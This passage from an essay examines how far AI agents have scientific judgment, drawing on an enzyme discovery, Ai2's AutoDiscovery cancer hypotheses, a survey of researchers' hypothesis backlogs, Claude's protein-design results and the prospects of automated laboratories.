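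Mestre's second explanation is worth taking seriously. Scripps News quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, as saying that AI tools are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Before any agent started, the team knew that this family of enzymes was a good place to look, that existing search programs would miss unusual features, and which database to use. The request for "interesting new examples" is very short, but a newcomer to biology would not have known to make it.

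Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for the agents' part of the analysis. That is a fairer comparison with the agents' 21 hours than Mestre's four years, which included much more than finding the enzymes.

The agents reached the same finding as a specialist. If they worked without any trace of the Copenhagen research, this is some evidence that they have good judgment about this kind of anomaly. Otherwise, it mainly shows that they can search quickly. A cleaner test would resemble the shadow evaluations in AI research. Specialists could identify several unpublished anomalies in a public database, keep them off all AI services, and count how many the agents found and how many worthless ones they also reported.

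The remaining work is mostly in the laboratory. Nobody knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and only experiments can show this. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, also quoted by Scripps News, says that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. People are doing that work for now, so the case is little evidence of whether Claude could choose the experiments.

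### Surprising hypotheses that made no clinical sense

AutoDiscovery, a system from the research institute Ai2, gives a clearer example of missing field knowledge. Ai2 used it in cancer research with Providence, a hospital group in the western United States. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports that some of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without an expert's context. The system became much more useful once Providence's researchers contributed what they knew.

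For example, suppose hospital records show that patients who saw more specialists died sooner. A program that ranks findings by statistical surprise might put this one near the top. A doctor would know that the sickest patients see the most specialists, and would move on to the next hypothesis.

AutoDiscovery was limited here by its judgment. It had the data and could analyze it, and a doctor could see that a hypothesis was implausible without any laboratory work. But much of the missing judgment may consist of facts that a doctor could write down. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, a scientist at Ai2, describes scientific taste as telling an interesting result from one that is trivial, implausible, already understood or unlikely to lead anywhere. Better access to the literature should help a system recognize what is already understood, and notes from clinicians should help it recognize much of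 what is implausible. Knowing that a result won't lead anywhere is more like knowing which problem to choose, and is probably harder to put in writing.

Ai2 could test how much of this knowledge can be written down by asking Providence's doctors to explain every rejection, giving AutoDiscovery their explanations, and running it on data from a different kind of cancer. If the doctors then rejected far fewer hypotheses, the system had mostly lacked ordinary domain expertise. If they rejected just as many, for new reasons each time, their judgment would be harder to pass on to the system.

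Experts sometimes miss problems. At the same event, Abraham Flaxman, an editor of a journal on privacy, described a researcher who used AI to test algorithms from his own published papers. The AI reported an error in one of them. The researcher investigated, agreed, and asked the journal to retract the paper. He could check the error on a computer because it concerned an algorithm, but a doubtful claim about how a tumour responds to treatment might take months of laboratory work to resolve.

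### More ideas than anyone can test

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, discusses the results with Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study. On average, the researchers reported saving about seven hours a week. But 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as testing.

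Nearly half of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. The work of checking varies by field. A mathematician may have to read a proof, while a biologist may have to run the experiment, in which case checking the AI's output means doing the research.

These figures come from a study by a company that sells AI, and they are researchers' estimates from their own experience rather than counts of discoveries. Even so, Google is unlikely to exaggerate the backlog, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

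Only about a quarter of the researchers surveyed said they were constrained by physical experiments or data collection, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Most named something else, so the survey does not show that bench time is now the limit everywhere.

A backlog of untested hypotheses also does not show whether a laboratory is short of bench time or judgment. Suppose a laboratory can test two hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number it thinks of from two to five. The backlog grows by three a month, and after a year the laboratory has tested 24 of its 60 ideas. If a tenth of the ideas are right, testing at random will find two or three of the six. A researcher whose choices are right twice as often will find about five in the same 24 tests. Better taste therefore becomes more valuable when ideas are easier to produce than to test, and an AI that produced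 fewer and better hypotheses would help more than one that produced a longer list.

Codreanu acknowledges that the study did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Laboratories could check by testing a random sample from their backlogs along with their researchers' favorite ideas. If the random ones did nearly as well, the researchers' judgment would add little and bench time would be the main limit.

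Codreanu thinks AI could also help choose among hypotheses, perhaps by scoring each for feasibility, novelty and expected value. These scores would be hard to weigh against one another, since a safe experiment may teach little and a valuable one may be expensive and likely to fail. AI may already be affecting which projects researchers choose. Most of the researchers said it had increased ambition and broadened research agendas, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If AI makes safe projects easier without making bold ones less risky, a researcher whose taste hasn't changed would sensibly choose more safe ones.

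### Could automated laboratories supply the practice?

Forecasters can reply that if judgment in biology comes from practice, AI companies can let an AI practice by connecting it to robots that run its experiments and return the results. Kyle Travaglini, a neuroscientist who spoke at the Ai2 event, hopes that agents will eventually control laboratory instruments directly, so that each result helps determine the next experiment.

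Robots could also produce the results of experiments that scientists decided against, which are missing from scientists' records. An automated laboratory could run all four experiments a scientist was choosing among, and an AI that saw the results could learn whether the scientist had chosen well. With enough comparisons, an AI company could train experimental taste directly. At 100 experiments a week, a laboratory would finish about 5,200 in a year, within the range of 2,100 to 5,600 examples that Gong and colleagues used to teach a model one social science's standards. Nobody knows whether learning to choose experiments takes a similar number.

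The results from 2026 are more encouraging about design than about robots. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets and succeeded for 14 of them. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. If every design had the same independent chance of working, ten designs for a target would include at least one success 92% to 99% of the time at Claude's rates, and 65% to 80% of the time at typical rates. The true figures are lower because designs for a difficult target tend to fail together. These are Anthropic's own results, and they are compared with typical projects, not with specialists working on the same 15 targets.

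Protein binding, like TasteVal, suits an AI because somebody has already chosen the target and a test shows whether each design worked. The result suggests that an AI can have good experimental taste in a laboratory science when the goal is measurable and many attempts can run in parallel. It does not show whether Claude would have chosen useful targets.

Laboratory robots are further behind, at least for the work biologists do by hand. Yoon and colleagues cite agents that have planned and carried out chemical syntheses from start to finish, but people still do all the experiments at Anthropic's biology laboratory. The Insider reports that the company is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with little human involvement. According to Scripps News, it is also investing in hardware that would let AI agents operate physical devices safely. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial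 College London, doubts that such automation will come soon. He thinks robots are not close to managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

Elani's objection matters for research taste as well as for speed. Robots are most useful for experiments that a laboratory repeats hundreds of times with small changes, whereas a new line of research often begins with an awkward experiment that nobody has done before. An AI that practiced only with robots would see few such experiments. It might become excellent at choosing the next protein design but still be poor at judging when to leave protein design for something else. It would also still have to wait for slow experiments.

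Simulation could remove the need for both robots and waiting. Hoifung Poon, who leads AI work at the drug company Recursion, proposes a "virtual tissue" that would predict how groups of cells behave, as a step towards a virtual patient. Reed's objection to simulated data applies here, but even a rough simulation could help an AI discard bad experiments, as long as the laboratory regularly checks the simulation's predictions against real cells.

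How soon automated laboratories could supply broad practice depends on how much ordinary laboratory work robots can already do. A biology department could estimate that share with little effort by listing every experiment it ran in the past year and counting those its robots could have repeated without human help.
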